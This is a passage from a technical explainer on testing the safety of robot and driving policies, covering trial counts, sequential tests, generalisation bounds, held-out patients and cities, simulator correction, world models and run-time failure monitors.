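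Driving that many miles would complete RAND's test only if no one died. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If this death counts as a failure, the required mileage rises to about 435 million. If it doesn't, the death rate for human drivers should also exclude deaths to which the driver contributed nothing, and that lower rate would also increase the required mileage.

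Critics of the comparison object that its human benchmark includes drunk drivers and older cars without modern safety equipment. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Many minor human crashes also go unreported, so analysts have to estimate their number, although underreporting is less of a problem for serious injuries. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that the mileage is too small to establish whether the system has a lower death rate than human drivers. The miles also come from several versions of the software, and adding them together assumes that no update made the system worse.

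The injury results are still strong evidence. Differences in vehicle age cannot easily explain an 85% reduction, and the pedestrian figure supports the same conclusion. But the results apply only to Waymo's system in the cities where it operated. A developer entering a new city with few local recordings cannot rely on them, and would need to drive 3.9 million miles there to support even the claim about injuries by testing alone.

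### Looking at the results before the end

Using the trial numbers in *CORE-RL*, a team could run 45 trials, stop if there are no failures, and otherwise continue to 77. GS and colleagues recommend increasing the number of trials adaptively in this way, but the limits they use assume that the number was fixed in advance. Suppose a team checks after 45, 77, 105 and 132 trials and stops as soon as the failures are within the allowance. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time would then pass about 20% of the time, twice the stated 10%, because each check gives it another chance to pass by luck.

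Sequential tests allow for this from the start. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one called N-SCORE for deciding whether a new policy is better than an old one. After each pair of trials, they update a running measure of evidence:

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\big(1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big),\qquad X_0=1$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the $n$th pair of scores for the new and old policies, each between 0 and 1. The factor $\xi_n$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much that pair counts and must be chosen before the scores are known. To limit the risk of a false conclusion to 5%, the team stops and declares the new policy better when $X_n$ reaches 20.

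This works like a bet that starts with one pound. If the new policy is no better, the bet does not make money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the pound ever grows to £20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. With $\xi_n$ fixed at 0.5, a success for the new policy paired with a failure for the old one multiplies the evidence (the money in the bet) by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row bring it above 20.

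The zero-failure bound is the riskiest version of this bet. To test whether one policy's injury rate is below 0.3%, the tester stakes all the money on each operation being safe. Every safe operation multiplies the money by $1/0.997$, and an injury loses all of it and ends the test. The money reaches 20 times its starting amount after 998 safe operations, the same number the zero-failure bound requires. If the tester stakes half the money each time, reaching that amount takes about 2,000 operations without an injury, and an injury halves the money and adds about 460 operations.

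### Grading what happened

Pass-or-fail scoring discards much of the information in a trial. If the old policy finishes one of six subtasks and the new policy finishes five, both are scored as failures, and the scores don't show that the new policy got further. N-SCORE can use the difference in subtasks completed.

Snyder and colleagues applied their method to existing results for two policies on household tasks such as cutting an apple and clearing a counter. The original plan had 50 real trials per policy on each of five tasks, or 500 in total. Sequential tests would have needed 15–25% fewer trials with pass-or-fail scores and about 45% fewer with graded scores, which give credit for partial completion. On the apple task, 50 trials per policy were not enough to tell the two policies apart with pass-or-fail scores, but 29 were enough with graded scores. In simulation, graded scores reduced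 the number of trials by about 70%. On one real task and one simulated task, neither kind of score led to a decision within the planned number of trials.

Progress scores can mislead in a safety test. A robot that completes five subtasks and then tears the bile duct would outscore one that stopped after the second because it could not see. The score has to measure something related to harm, such as peak force on tissue or the closest distance between the scissors and a structure that must stay intact. For SRT-H, it could be the number of corrections that followed a movement towards the wrong tube. But predicting injuries from near misses requires evidence of how often near misses lead to injuries, which no surgical study of these policies has supplied.

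N-SCORE can establish that version two is better than version one, which is useful during development, but it isn't enough for an assurance argument because both versions may still be too dangerous to use. It also needs independent trials as much as the simple bound does, so seventeen graded steps on one organ count as only one trial.

### One limit for several conditions

A limit on the average injury rate can hide a higher rate in some patients. If one patient in ten has a crossed artery, 1,000 operations will include about 100 such patients. If nobody is injured, the limit is 0.3% overall but 3% for patients with a crossed artery. The hospital could truthfully claim a limit of 0.3% while operating on patients for whom the best available limit is 3%.

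Testing each condition separately also raises the chance that at least one limit is wrong. With nine conditions and a 90% confidence limit for each, that chance can be far more than 10%. *CORE-RL* uses the standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the conditions. To be 90% confident in all nine limits together, the tester needs about 98.9% confidence in each. Showing that the failure rate is below 5%, when no trial fails, then takes 88 trials per condition instead of 45, or 792 in total. The total is large mainly because there are nine conditions, since the correction less than doubles the trials needed for each.

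GS and colleagues tested simulated robots in this way, running 10,000 trials for each combination of three levels of sensor noise and three levels of movement noise. Their policies had learned by trial and error instead of from demonstrations, but the same statistics apply to any policy. The table shows some of the best policy's results on a task in which a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The highest acceptable limit was 5%.

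| Noise, as a share of the full range | Failures observed | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |
| 10% in movements | 3.0% | 3.4% | Pass |
| 5% in sensors | 38.9% | 40.0% | Fail |

The policy's operating domain could therefore include inaccurate motors but not this level of sensor noise. An average over the conditions would have hidden this difference. But the limits hold only for the combinations tested, and 4% sensor noise remains an open question.

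*CORE-RL* counts a run as a failure if the robot either misses its goal or exceeds a set amount of unsafe behaviour, so a policy can't look safe by giving up early. In a task with a simulated car, one policy never missed its goal but exceeded the safety limit in 19.5% of runs. In the goal-reaching task, cutting the permitted amount of unsafe behaviour to a quarter raised the best policy's average upper limit on failure rate under small, deliberately chosen disturbances from 3.3% to 47.5%, although the policy behaved the same way. For a patient or passenger, it would be better to report injuries and unfinished tasks separately as well, since the combined figure does not show which kind of failure is more common.

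### Guarantees for settings the policy has not met

The bounds so far assume that testing happens after training. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, showed how to use the same settings both to improve a policy and to support a guarantee about how it performs in new ones. They applied this to obstacle avoidance and grasping. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, extended it to policies that begin by copying experts.

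Their method has two stages. A network first learns from demonstrations to produce a whole family of policies, each selected by a short code. One code might lead a robot to grasp the left of a mug's rim and another the right. The codes start with a standard probability distribution, $P_0$. Engineers then run policies from this family in $N$ fresh settings and shift the distribution towards codes that work, which gives a new distribution $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of settings, the following holds:

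$$C_{\mathcal D}(P)\;\le\;C_S(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\!\big(2\sqrt N/\delta\big)}{2N}}$$

$C_S(P)$ is the average cost in the $N$ settings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $C_{\mathcal D}(P)$ is the expected cost in new settings. The term $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far the second stage moved the distribution. It penalises tuning because a policy that needed a lot of adjustment to succeed in these settings may have become too specialised to them. Good demonstrations keep the penalty low by providing a family of policies that already works fairly well.

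Suppose a policy has no failures in 1,000 settings, the KL term is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.01. The formula then gives an upper bound of 9.7% on the failure rate. The tighter version that Ren and colleagues use for their final figures would give about 1.9%. An ordinary test of a finished policy on 1,000 fresh settings, also with no failures and 99% confidence, would give 0.46%. So the method does not reduce the number of settings needed to show that a policy is safe, but it removes the need for a separate test set, which helps most when settings are scarce.

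The demonstrations may come from a different distribution than the $N$ settings, which is useful for robots that learn from few demonstrations. A surgeon could demonstrate on a handful of organs if the second stage then used thousands. But that stage runs many imperfect policies in every setting, and some runs fail, so nobody could do it on patients. Ren and colleagues did it in a simulator and also tested two of their tasks, grasping and pushing, on a real robot arm. The mathematical guarantee covers real objects only if they, and the physics of handling them, can count as draws from the distribution the simulator used.

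The new settings must also come from the same distribution as the $N$ settings. Engineers don't need to know the distribution, but they must sample from it independently. A thousand patients from one hospital support a claim about future patients there as long as the mix of patients and the way doctors refer them stay the same, but they don't support the same claim about a hospital abroad. Some run-time monitors decide when to raise an alarm using conformal thresholds, which usually rest on a similar assumption.

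Some bounds allow a limited shift. If $\mathcal D'$ is the distribution in use, two simple ones are

$$C_{\mathcal D'}\le C_{\mathcal D}+\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\mathcal D'}\le w\,C_{\mathcal D}$$

where $\tau$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of settings, and $w$ is the most by which any setting can be more common in use than in testing. Suppose tests have shown an injury rate below 0.3% at a hospital where 1% of patients have a crossed artery, and the robot moves to one where 10% do. If nothing else differs, $\tau$ is 0.09 and $w$ is 10. The first bound gives 9.3% and the second 3%.

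If the first hospital had no patients with a crossed artery, $w$ would be infinite and the second bound would be useless. The first bound would be 10.3%, which in effect assumes that the robot injures every patient with the new anatomy. The original tests cannot provide $\tau$ or $w$. Before the robot arrives, somebody has to find out how common the anatomy is at the new hospital, for instance from existing scans or operation videos.

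## Testing a policy in simulators, on tissue and in new places

A statistical limit applies only to the kinds of setting sampled in the trials, so engineers have to choose the settings before they count the trials. They can start by listing what varies in use and could make a movement dangerous. For the clipping robot, the list would include the position of the artery, the stiffness of the tissue, inflammation, bleeding and the angle of the endoscope. For a car, it would include the road layout, traffic rules, weather, light and the behaviour of other road users.

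A policy that copes with one of these changes may fail badly on another, so a developer who tests only one could choose the wrong policy. Moghani, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *SUFIA-BC*, trained policies in a surgical simulator with 50 demonstrations per task. A diffusion policy that received 3D points instead of colour images lifted the needle used in the demonstrations in 88% of runs, compared with 70% for a version of ACT with several cameras. On four needles of other sizes and shapes, the diffusion policy's average fell to 18% and ACT's to 51%. But when the team replaced the main camera view with a completely different one, the policies that used images failed on most tasks, while the performance of those that used 3D points dropped much less.

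Testing factors one at a time already takes many runs. Wang and colleagues needed 32 configurations to study three factors in suture following, or about 640 runs at 20 runs each. Factors can also interact, for example if dim light matters only when there is blood on the lens. Four factors with three levels each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen combinations include every pair of levels from any two factors once. Testing those nine is a quick way to look for problems caused by two factors together, though one trial per combination is far too few to estimate a failure rate.

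### Holding out whole patients and cities

Suppose the invented hospital again has 10,000 recorded clip placements, 1,000 from each of 10 patients, and this time one patient has an artery across the duct. The developers count a prediction as correct if the clip would land within 1 mm of where the surgeon put it. They first hold out a random tenth of the placements. Then they hold out one patient at a time and train a new policy on the other nine.

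| What the developers hold out | Nine ordinary patients | Patient with crossed artery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of placements | 98% | 95% | 97.7% |
| One whole patient at a time | 96% | 30% | 89.4% |

The random split leaves about 900 placements from the patient with the crossed artery in the training data. Holding out the whole patient shows the failure, but the 89% average still obscures most of it, so the hospital should report that patient's 30% separately. One patient is enough to warn of a problem, but not to estimate how the policy would do on others with this anatomy. The procedure tests ten policies, each trained on nine patients, so the final policy, trained on all ten, still needs a test on new patients.

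The standard split of NAVSIM has the same weakness. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM's first version lie within 4 m of a training scene. They divided the four cities into separate regions for training and testing, and trained one copy of each policy on the standard split and another on the geographic one. They compared the two copies on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, although the copy trained on the standard split had often trained on other drives through the same places.

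| Policy | Score, standard split | Score, geographic split | Scenes scoring zero, standard split | Scenes scoring zero, geographic split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Policy without cameras | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

For two of the policies, the share of complete failures roughly doubled. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at places where a drive from the standard training set had passed, but only 0.7 elsewhere. Policies trained on the standard split also predicted stretches of road that no camera could see, which suggests they had memorised the locations. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* reported a similar problem in 2023 for software that maps roads from camera images. The four policies kept the same ranking on both splits, but the best published scores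 on NAVSIM differ by less than a point, much less than the effect of memorised locations.

An earlier study found no such drop when it removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the policy on the second version of NAVSIM. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other policies on recorded scenes. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, because the two studies used different policies and the artificial camera views in NAVSIM's second version may also make a place harder to recognise.

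Comparing each policy on its own test set would have hidden most of the loss. Latent TransFuser scored almost the same on the standard test set (80.7) and the geographic one (80.4) because the geographic set was easier. The policy without cameras, which cannot recognise any place, scored 2.3 points higher on the geographic set.

Hospitals differ in their surgical methods as well as their patients. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows*, trained separate models in London, Milan and Beijing to recognise the current phase of a prostate removal from video. These models do not control a robot, but a planner like SRT-H's also has to work out which step comes next. The Milan model labelled 87% of frames correctly on new recordings from Milan and 72% on nine recordings from London. The Beijing model's accuracy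 fell from 89% on recordings from Beijing to 63% on those from London. Surgeons at the three hospitals often did the steps in a different order, which may explain some of the errors.

Results for some phases were much worse than the overall figures. The Beijing model recognised only 13% of the frames in which London surgeons were dissecting the back of the bladder neck, while the Milan model recognised 49%. When Liu and colleagues averaged the two models' predictions, overall accuracy rose to 75%, but recognition of this phase fell from the Milan model's 49% to 26%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have preferred the combined model.

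### From a simulator to the first patients

Surgical teams can test a policy in increasingly realistic stages. The table gives the usual order, although some projects skip stages.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Large errors and sensitivity to chosen changes, over thousands of runs | How real tissue sticks, tears or bleeds |
| Artificial tissue | Faults in the real robot, cameras and timing | Differences between patients |
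| Ex vivo organs | Effects of natural variation and visible tissue damage | Active bleeding, breathing and later complications |
| Human cadaver | Problems with human anatomy and reach inside the body | Blood flow and how living tissue responds |
| Living animal | Effects of bleeding, breathing and heat from instruments | Human anatomy and disease |
| First patients | How the policy works with a surgical team on human disease | Rare injuries and results in excluded patients |

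Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next, as SurgVIL's needle policies showed when they were moved from a suture pad to animal organs. The early stages are useful mainly for finding failures cheaply and without hurting anyone.

Simulators are weakest at soft tissue. Moghani and colleagues build their organs from CT scans, which do not capture connective tissue well. Surgeons clear away this tissue to expose the duct and artery, so a simulated organ can look convincing and still lack what makes the dissection difficult. But engineers cannot repeat physical tests exactly. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* reports that cable-driven surgical robots vary from one machine to another and that people have to reset the scene by hand after each run.

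Tests on live animals can reveal problems outside the policy. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a policy for removing the appendix. The team tested it in a simulator and then on four rabbits. The surgeon positioned the instruments, told the policy which phase to perform and could take back control at any time. In three animals, the policy finished its part in 15 to 34 seconds and fired the electrosurgical instrument for 3 to 5 seconds. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over one arm with its joints in an awkward position, and a safety check stopped the arm before the policy could act.

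This is stronger evidence of feasibility than a test on removed organs, but we can learn little from it about the failure rate. Even if we leave out the fourth animal, three completed runs are compatible with a failure rate of 63%. The first human trials have the same limitation, especially if the team starts with low-risk patients and a surgeon ready to intervene.

### From recordings to public roads

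Driving tests usually begin with replay, in which engineers run the policy on recorded drives and compare its plan with what the driver did. Replay uses real camera images and can cover huge numbers of places, so it is good for finding pedestrians that the policy misses. But replay is an open-loop test, and *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that making the policy plan more often may not be enough to close the gap with closed-loop results.

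Closed-loop simulation shows what happens after the car leaves the recorded path, but the simulator must then generate views that no camera recorded. *FlowSim* (2026) notes that many reconstructed scenes are fitted to a single recorded drive, so they become less reliable as the car moves away from it. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how far to the side of the recorded path a simulated car could move before its object detector got much worse. The limit was 3 m for one policy and 2 m for another. They also stopped trusting the images when the car's heading differed from the recording by more than 10 degrees.

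Across all tests, 78% of simulation steps were within the limits used. Only 64% of the collisions that were the policy's fault began in a step within those limits, so poor images may have contributed to the other 36%. If engineers record where each failure happened, they can check these doubtful cases separately.

The behaviour of other cars affects the results even more. In many simulators, these cars only replay recorded movements, so they drive into a test car that has slowed down. Li and colleagues ran 656 pairs of tests, one with recorded traffic and one with reactive traffic that could brake. With reactive traffic, collisions that were not the policy's fault fell from 195 to 9. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be due to chance. The team did not test whether the reactive traffic behaves like real drivers, and the simulator does not yet include traffic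 lights or weather.

A test track adds real brakes, tyres, sensors and delays. Engineers can wet the surface and send a dummy pedestrian into the road at the same moment in every run. However, a track has only a few road layouts, and everyone on it knows what is about to happen.

Supervised road use finally puts the car among people who are not part of the test. It can reveal local habits and road layouts that nobody thought to simulate, but if the safety driver intervenes by braking, engineers don't know whether the policy would have braked a moment later. They can continue the drive in a simulator from that point, but the answer depends on the simulator's accuracy. They should also keep some cities out of training and save them for the final test, for the same reason that the hospital should hold out whole patients.

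### Searching for failures

Dangerous events are rare in ordinary driving, so engineers also test short scenarios in which something could go wrong. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van, and engineers can vary the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. Regulations prescribe some scenarios, and others come from failures on the road. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a simulator that starts shortly before a recorded failure, gives the policy time to react and then generates new camera images as the policy drives. Engineers can rerun the event after every software update to check whether the failure has returned.

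An automated search can choose the speed and distance. It runs the scenario, measures how close the car came to the pedestrian, and adjusts both values to bring the car closer on the next run. For the clipping robot, the search could vary the artery's position and the tissue's stiffness to find cases where the clip comes closest to the common bile duct.

The share of these runs that end in a collision is not a failure rate, because the search deliberately favours dangerous settings. If engineers know how often each setting occurs in real use, they can correct for this through importance sampling:

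$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $p(s_i)$ is how often setting $s_i$ occurs in use, $q(s_i)$ is how often the engineers chose to test it, and $c_i$ is 1 if the run ended in a collision and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pedestrian steps out less than 10 m ahead in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The engineers use this distance in 500 of 1,000 simulated encounters and longer distances in the rest. The car hits the pedestrian in 200 of the short-distance runs and in none of the others. The raw collision rate is 20%, but each collision has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$, so the estimated rate in use is 4 in 100,000 encounters.

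This estimate could still be far too low, because focusing tests on the most dangerous cases leaves a lot of uncertainty about the common ones. The 500 runs at longer distances had no collisions, but that only rules out a collision rate above about 0.6% there. Almost all real encounters are at these distances, so the overall rate could be 150 times the estimate.

The frequencies $p$ are also hard to find. If pedestrians step out at short distances ten times as often in a new city, the estimate is ten times too low there. Badithela and colleagues note that importance sampling can give biased results when the simulator does not match the real distribution of settings. If an optimiser keeps changing how it chooses tests, the engineers may not know $q$. They can use the optimiser to find dangerous settings first, and then draw new tests from a fixed distribution.

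A search may also find faults in the simulator instead of the policy. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, distinguishes between judging ordinary runs and judging runs that a search has selected. Errors tend to average out over ordinary runs, but a search for high scores favours the cases that a method scores too highly. Similarly, a search for collisions can find cases where the simulator wrongly produces them. Engineers therefore need to reproduce important failures in another simulator or on a track. If they then train the policy on those failures, they need new scenarios to test it.

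### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Instead of trusting a simulator or ignoring it, engineers can measure its error. In the method of Badithela and colleagues, called SureSim, they run a small number of real trials and recreate each one in simulation. They also run a much larger number of trials in simulation only. One version of their estimator is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j\;+\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

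The first term is the average score in the $N$ extra simulated trials. The second is the average difference between the real score $Y_i$ and the simulated score $f_i$ in the $n$ paired trials. If the simulated scores are 10 points too high on average, the second term subtracts about 10 points. A badly biased simulator can still be useful if its error varies little from trial to trial.

Suppose a team has 50 paired trials and 2,000 extra simulated ones. The variance of the outcomes is 0.16 in both, as it would be for a policy with an 80% success rate, and the variance of the difference is 0.06. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each estimate, are

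$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{50}}\approx0.057\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{0.06}{50}+\frac{0.16}{2000}}\approx0.036$$

for real trials alone and for the combined method. The combined result is as precise as 125 real trials would be. More simulation would barely improve it, because even an unlimited number of simulated trials would leave a standard error of 0.035 from the 50 pairs.

These numbers imply a correlation of 0.81 between paired real and simulated outcomes. If both have the same variance, the correlation must be above 0.5 for this estimator to help. Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm picking up toy kitchen items and similar objects, using 60 paired trials. It reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% when the correlation was 0.72, by more than 20% when it was 0.59, and not at all when it was about −0.05.

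To pair real and simulated trials, the team matched the object's position and the policy's random seed, but a tiny difference could still turn a success into a failure. They therefore averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real starting position. The guarantee also requires the extra simulated settings to come from the same distribution as the real ones. The team could only approximate this, because the extra objects came from a separate collection of 3D models.

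The method helps much less with rare injuries. Suppose a surgical policy injures 0.3% of patients, but the simulator never shows an injury. Fifty paired operations would have an 86% chance of including no injuries, in which case the corrected estimate would be zero. Without further assumptions about the simulator, no valid 95% upper limit could then be below about 6%, however many simulated operations the team added. Paired trials are more informative about quantities that vary in every run, such as the force on the tissue.

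The correction also applies only to the policy and settings in the paired trials. Pairs recorded on artificial tissue do not measure the simulator's error for patients. Wan and colleagues argue that engineers would need to recalculate the correction after retraining, because the new policy may reach situations that the old one never did.

### Simulators that learn from video

A world model is a network that learns to predict what the cameras will show after a robot's next movements. Engineers can use it as a closed-loop simulator without specifying the mechanics of every tissue. Cosmos-H-Surgical uses world models to produce training data, and *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* uses them to test policies.

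*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* tested three policies, each at two stages of training, on four needle and suture tasks, both on the real robot and in videos generated by a world model. Success rates in the videos had a correlation of 0.72 with those on the robot, but were 14 percentage points too high on average. In some videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that had missed it. A world model trained without recordings of failures overstated success by 33 points.

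On pig gallbladders, a version of SRT-H succeeded in 7 of 9 real trials and 8 of 9 simulated ones. This is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because one that showed success every time would have been only two trials off. The gallbladder training data also contained no final failures, only successes and recoveries, although failures had been important for accuracy on the other tasks.

World models for other robots have done better. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between real and predicted success rates for six policies, each tested in the same 90 situations. This was easier than a full closed-loop test because the world model received each policy's sequence of movements, and the policy didn't have to react to generated images. *ProWorld* (2026) tested policies in closed loop and reports a correlation of 0.95.

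A high correlation means that a world model can help developers choose between policies, but its success rates may still be wrong. According to the line fitted in *ProWorld*, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 19% of the time, or 26% if the world model had not been trained on failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other world models often showed a task being completed after a failed grasp. Its own method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator. World models can also underestimate success. *ViTacWorld* (2026) reports success rates that were 9 points too low on average and 26 points too low in one case.

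These comparisons all concern success, but *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that a test simulator should also preserve the risks seen in the real world. Success cannot be used to measure safety here, because Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks with separate safety checks, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

Somebody also has to decide whether each generated run succeeded, and a person cannot watch thousands of videos. *No Free Checker* mainly finds that judgments tend to become less trustworthy as they become cheaper and easier to obtain. In one study it covers, an automated judge was eight points less accurate on generated videos than on recordings of the same tasks. For two of the world-model test systems in the survey, nobody had measured the judge's accuracy on generated video.

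A more serious problem is that the policy and simulator may fail on the same cases. SRT-H and the gallbladder version of *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* learned from the same recordings, which left out organs with crossed arteries. If an engineer started a simulation with an image of a crossed artery, the policy might put the clip in the wrong place, and the simulator might then show a successful clipping like those in its training data. The engineer could run thousands of these simulations without discovering the mistake.

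A second simulator can help expose errors in the first. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares a world model with a simulator built from reconstructed scenes, keeping the driving policy, traffic and starting positions the same. If the results differ, at least one simulator is wrong, but if they agree, both may still lack the same rare event. The project also explores turning its world model's network into a driving policy. Using that policy with the world model could make shared errors more likely. The safest check is paired real trials in settings that neither the policy nor the simulator has trained on. For the clipping robot, this means keeping some organs with crossed arteries out of both training sets.

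## Detecting unfamiliar situations and restricting the robot's actions

Tests cannot cover every patient or road that a policy will encounter in use, so engineers can add two kinds of protective software. A run-time monitor raises an alarm when the situation or the policy's behaviour looks abnormal. A safety filter changes or blocks any movement that would break a stated limit, even when nothing looks abnormal.

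### From a score to an alarm

Several times a second, a monitor computes a score for how unfamiliar the scene is or how inconsistent the robot's behaviour is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm that triggers a fallback action, such as holding still or handing control to the surgeon.

One common score is ensemble disagreement. Engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting values. The copies tend to agree on inputs like the training data, where they all learned the same answers, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. If $K$ copies propose positions $p_1,\dots,p_K$ with average $\bar p$, their disagreement is

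$$D=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert p_k-\bar p\rVert^2$$

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) used five networks to pull chicken and bovine tissue into a required shape. The networks had learned from a simulated box instead of demonstrations, but the disagreement score works the same way in either case. The size of the disagreement barely separated successful runs from failed ones. The change in disagreement at the start of a run was far more informative, because disagreement usually fell more in runs that went on to succeed. However, networks trained on the same recordings can share a mistake. If none of them has seen a crossed artery, they may all aim at the same wrong place.

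A density score measures how typical an observation is of successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a network to convert observations from successful demonstrations into random noise centred on zero. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from zero, so its squared distance from zero is the score. Each check took about 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for another method that samples 256 possible movement sequences.

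Some failures, such as a needle slowly slipping from the gripper, look normal in any single image. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore score short stretches of movement. Their world model learned from successful demonstrations what a camera should show four time steps later, given the recent images and the robot's commands. If the needle does not follow the gripper, the new image no longer fits the commands and the score rises.

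Su and colleagues, who proposed cutting action chunks short, decide where to stop each chunk by having the policy generate it twice from almost the same random starting point. Where the two versions diverge, the robot discards the remaining movements and takes new images. This raised successes from 11 to 16 out of 20 on artificial tissue, and from 11 to 12 out of 20 with a needle. In a separate comparison, the robot cut the tissue successfully in 7 of 10 runs with this method and in 6 of 10 with the best fixed chunk length, so much of the benefit may come from using shorter chunks.

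### How many failures the monitors caught

Huang and colleagues ran the broadest surgical comparison, with 320 failed and 80 successful runs on four tasks. Two tasks were in simulation and two were on the da Vinci Research Kit, a version of the da Vinci robot that researchers can program. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a different world-model score on recordings of a two-armed robot plugging in cables.

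| Monitor | Test | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in disagreement, five networks (Thompson and colleagues) | Animal tissue, 40 runs | 90.5% | 21.1% |
| Change in disagreement, three policies (Huang and colleagues) | Four surgical tasks | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Density score, wrist camera (Huang and colleagues) | Same tasks | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| World model, wrist camera (Huang and colleagues) | Same tasks | 95.6% | 2.5% |
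| World model, fixed camera (Huang and colleagues) | Same tasks | 46.2% | 0% |
| World-model uncertainty (Ward and colleagues) | Cable handling, 16 runs | 95.1% | 12.1% |

The choice of camera affected detection more than most changes of method did. This is a problem for keyhole surgery, where an endoscope may provide the only view. With the fixed camera, the world model flagged only 3 of 20 runs that started with the needle in an unfamiliar position, while the density score flagged 19. Huang and colleagues suggest that a world model is less sensitive when the recent images it relies on are already abnormal. Raising an alarm when either score was high increased detection with the fixed camera to 64%, still without a false alarm.

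The headline detection rate may also overstate how many failures the monitor would catch in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by forcing the gripper open. With the wrist camera, the monitor caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the policy's own failures. All the tissue was artificial, and one operator recorded all the demonstrations.

A monitor's results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another. Ward and colleagues' score measures the world model's uncertainty about its prediction. When Huang and colleagues adapted it to their own world model and surgical tasks, it detected 4.1% of failures with the wrist camera. Thompson and colleagues' threshold still worked when they moved from chicken to bovine tissue, but on a two-armed task it triggered requests for human help in 7 of 10 runs, when only one run needed it.

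Thompson and colleagues report that their monitor cut the failure rate from 52.5% to 5%, counting every run that a person completed after an alarm as a success. Of the 17 runs that the robot finished alone, two (12%) failed.

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor's false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a policy fails in 1 of every 100 runs and its monitor performs as well as the best one in the table. In 10,000 runs, the monitor would catch about 96 of the 100 failures and raise about 248 false alarms. Fewer than three in ten alarms would be real, and a surgeon who learns this may start to ignore them.

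Some monitors learn from failures as well as successes. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. In simulation, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 82% of the time on tasks it had trained on and 78% on new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 85% on familiar simulated tasks and 83% on new ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so random guessing would score 50%. Xu and colleagues, who used no failures in training, reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, taking the best score for each test.

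### How much warning an alarm gives

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the wrist-camera monitor raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, excluding failures it missed. On the real robot, the average delay ranged from 0.07 seconds when the gripper lost hold of tissue to 1.70 seconds when the camera image froze. A simple check for repeated images would probably catch a frozen camera sooner.

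A delay of one second may be acceptable if a needle has fallen onto a pad. But an instrument moving at 15 mm per second travels 15 mm in that time, and a clip that closes in 10 time steps, at 30 steps per second, shuts in a third of a second. Irreversible movements therefore need a check before they start. The clipping robot could pause with the clip open around the tube and continue only if the score is low and the surgeon confirms the target.

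*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a monitor can achieve a short detection time by raising an alarm immediately in every run. Detection time is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate.

### Setting the threshold from a few runs

Engineers often choose the threshold by conformal calibration. They run the finished policy in $n$ independent settings, keep only successful runs, and record the highest score in each. They sort these $n$ scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position

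$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

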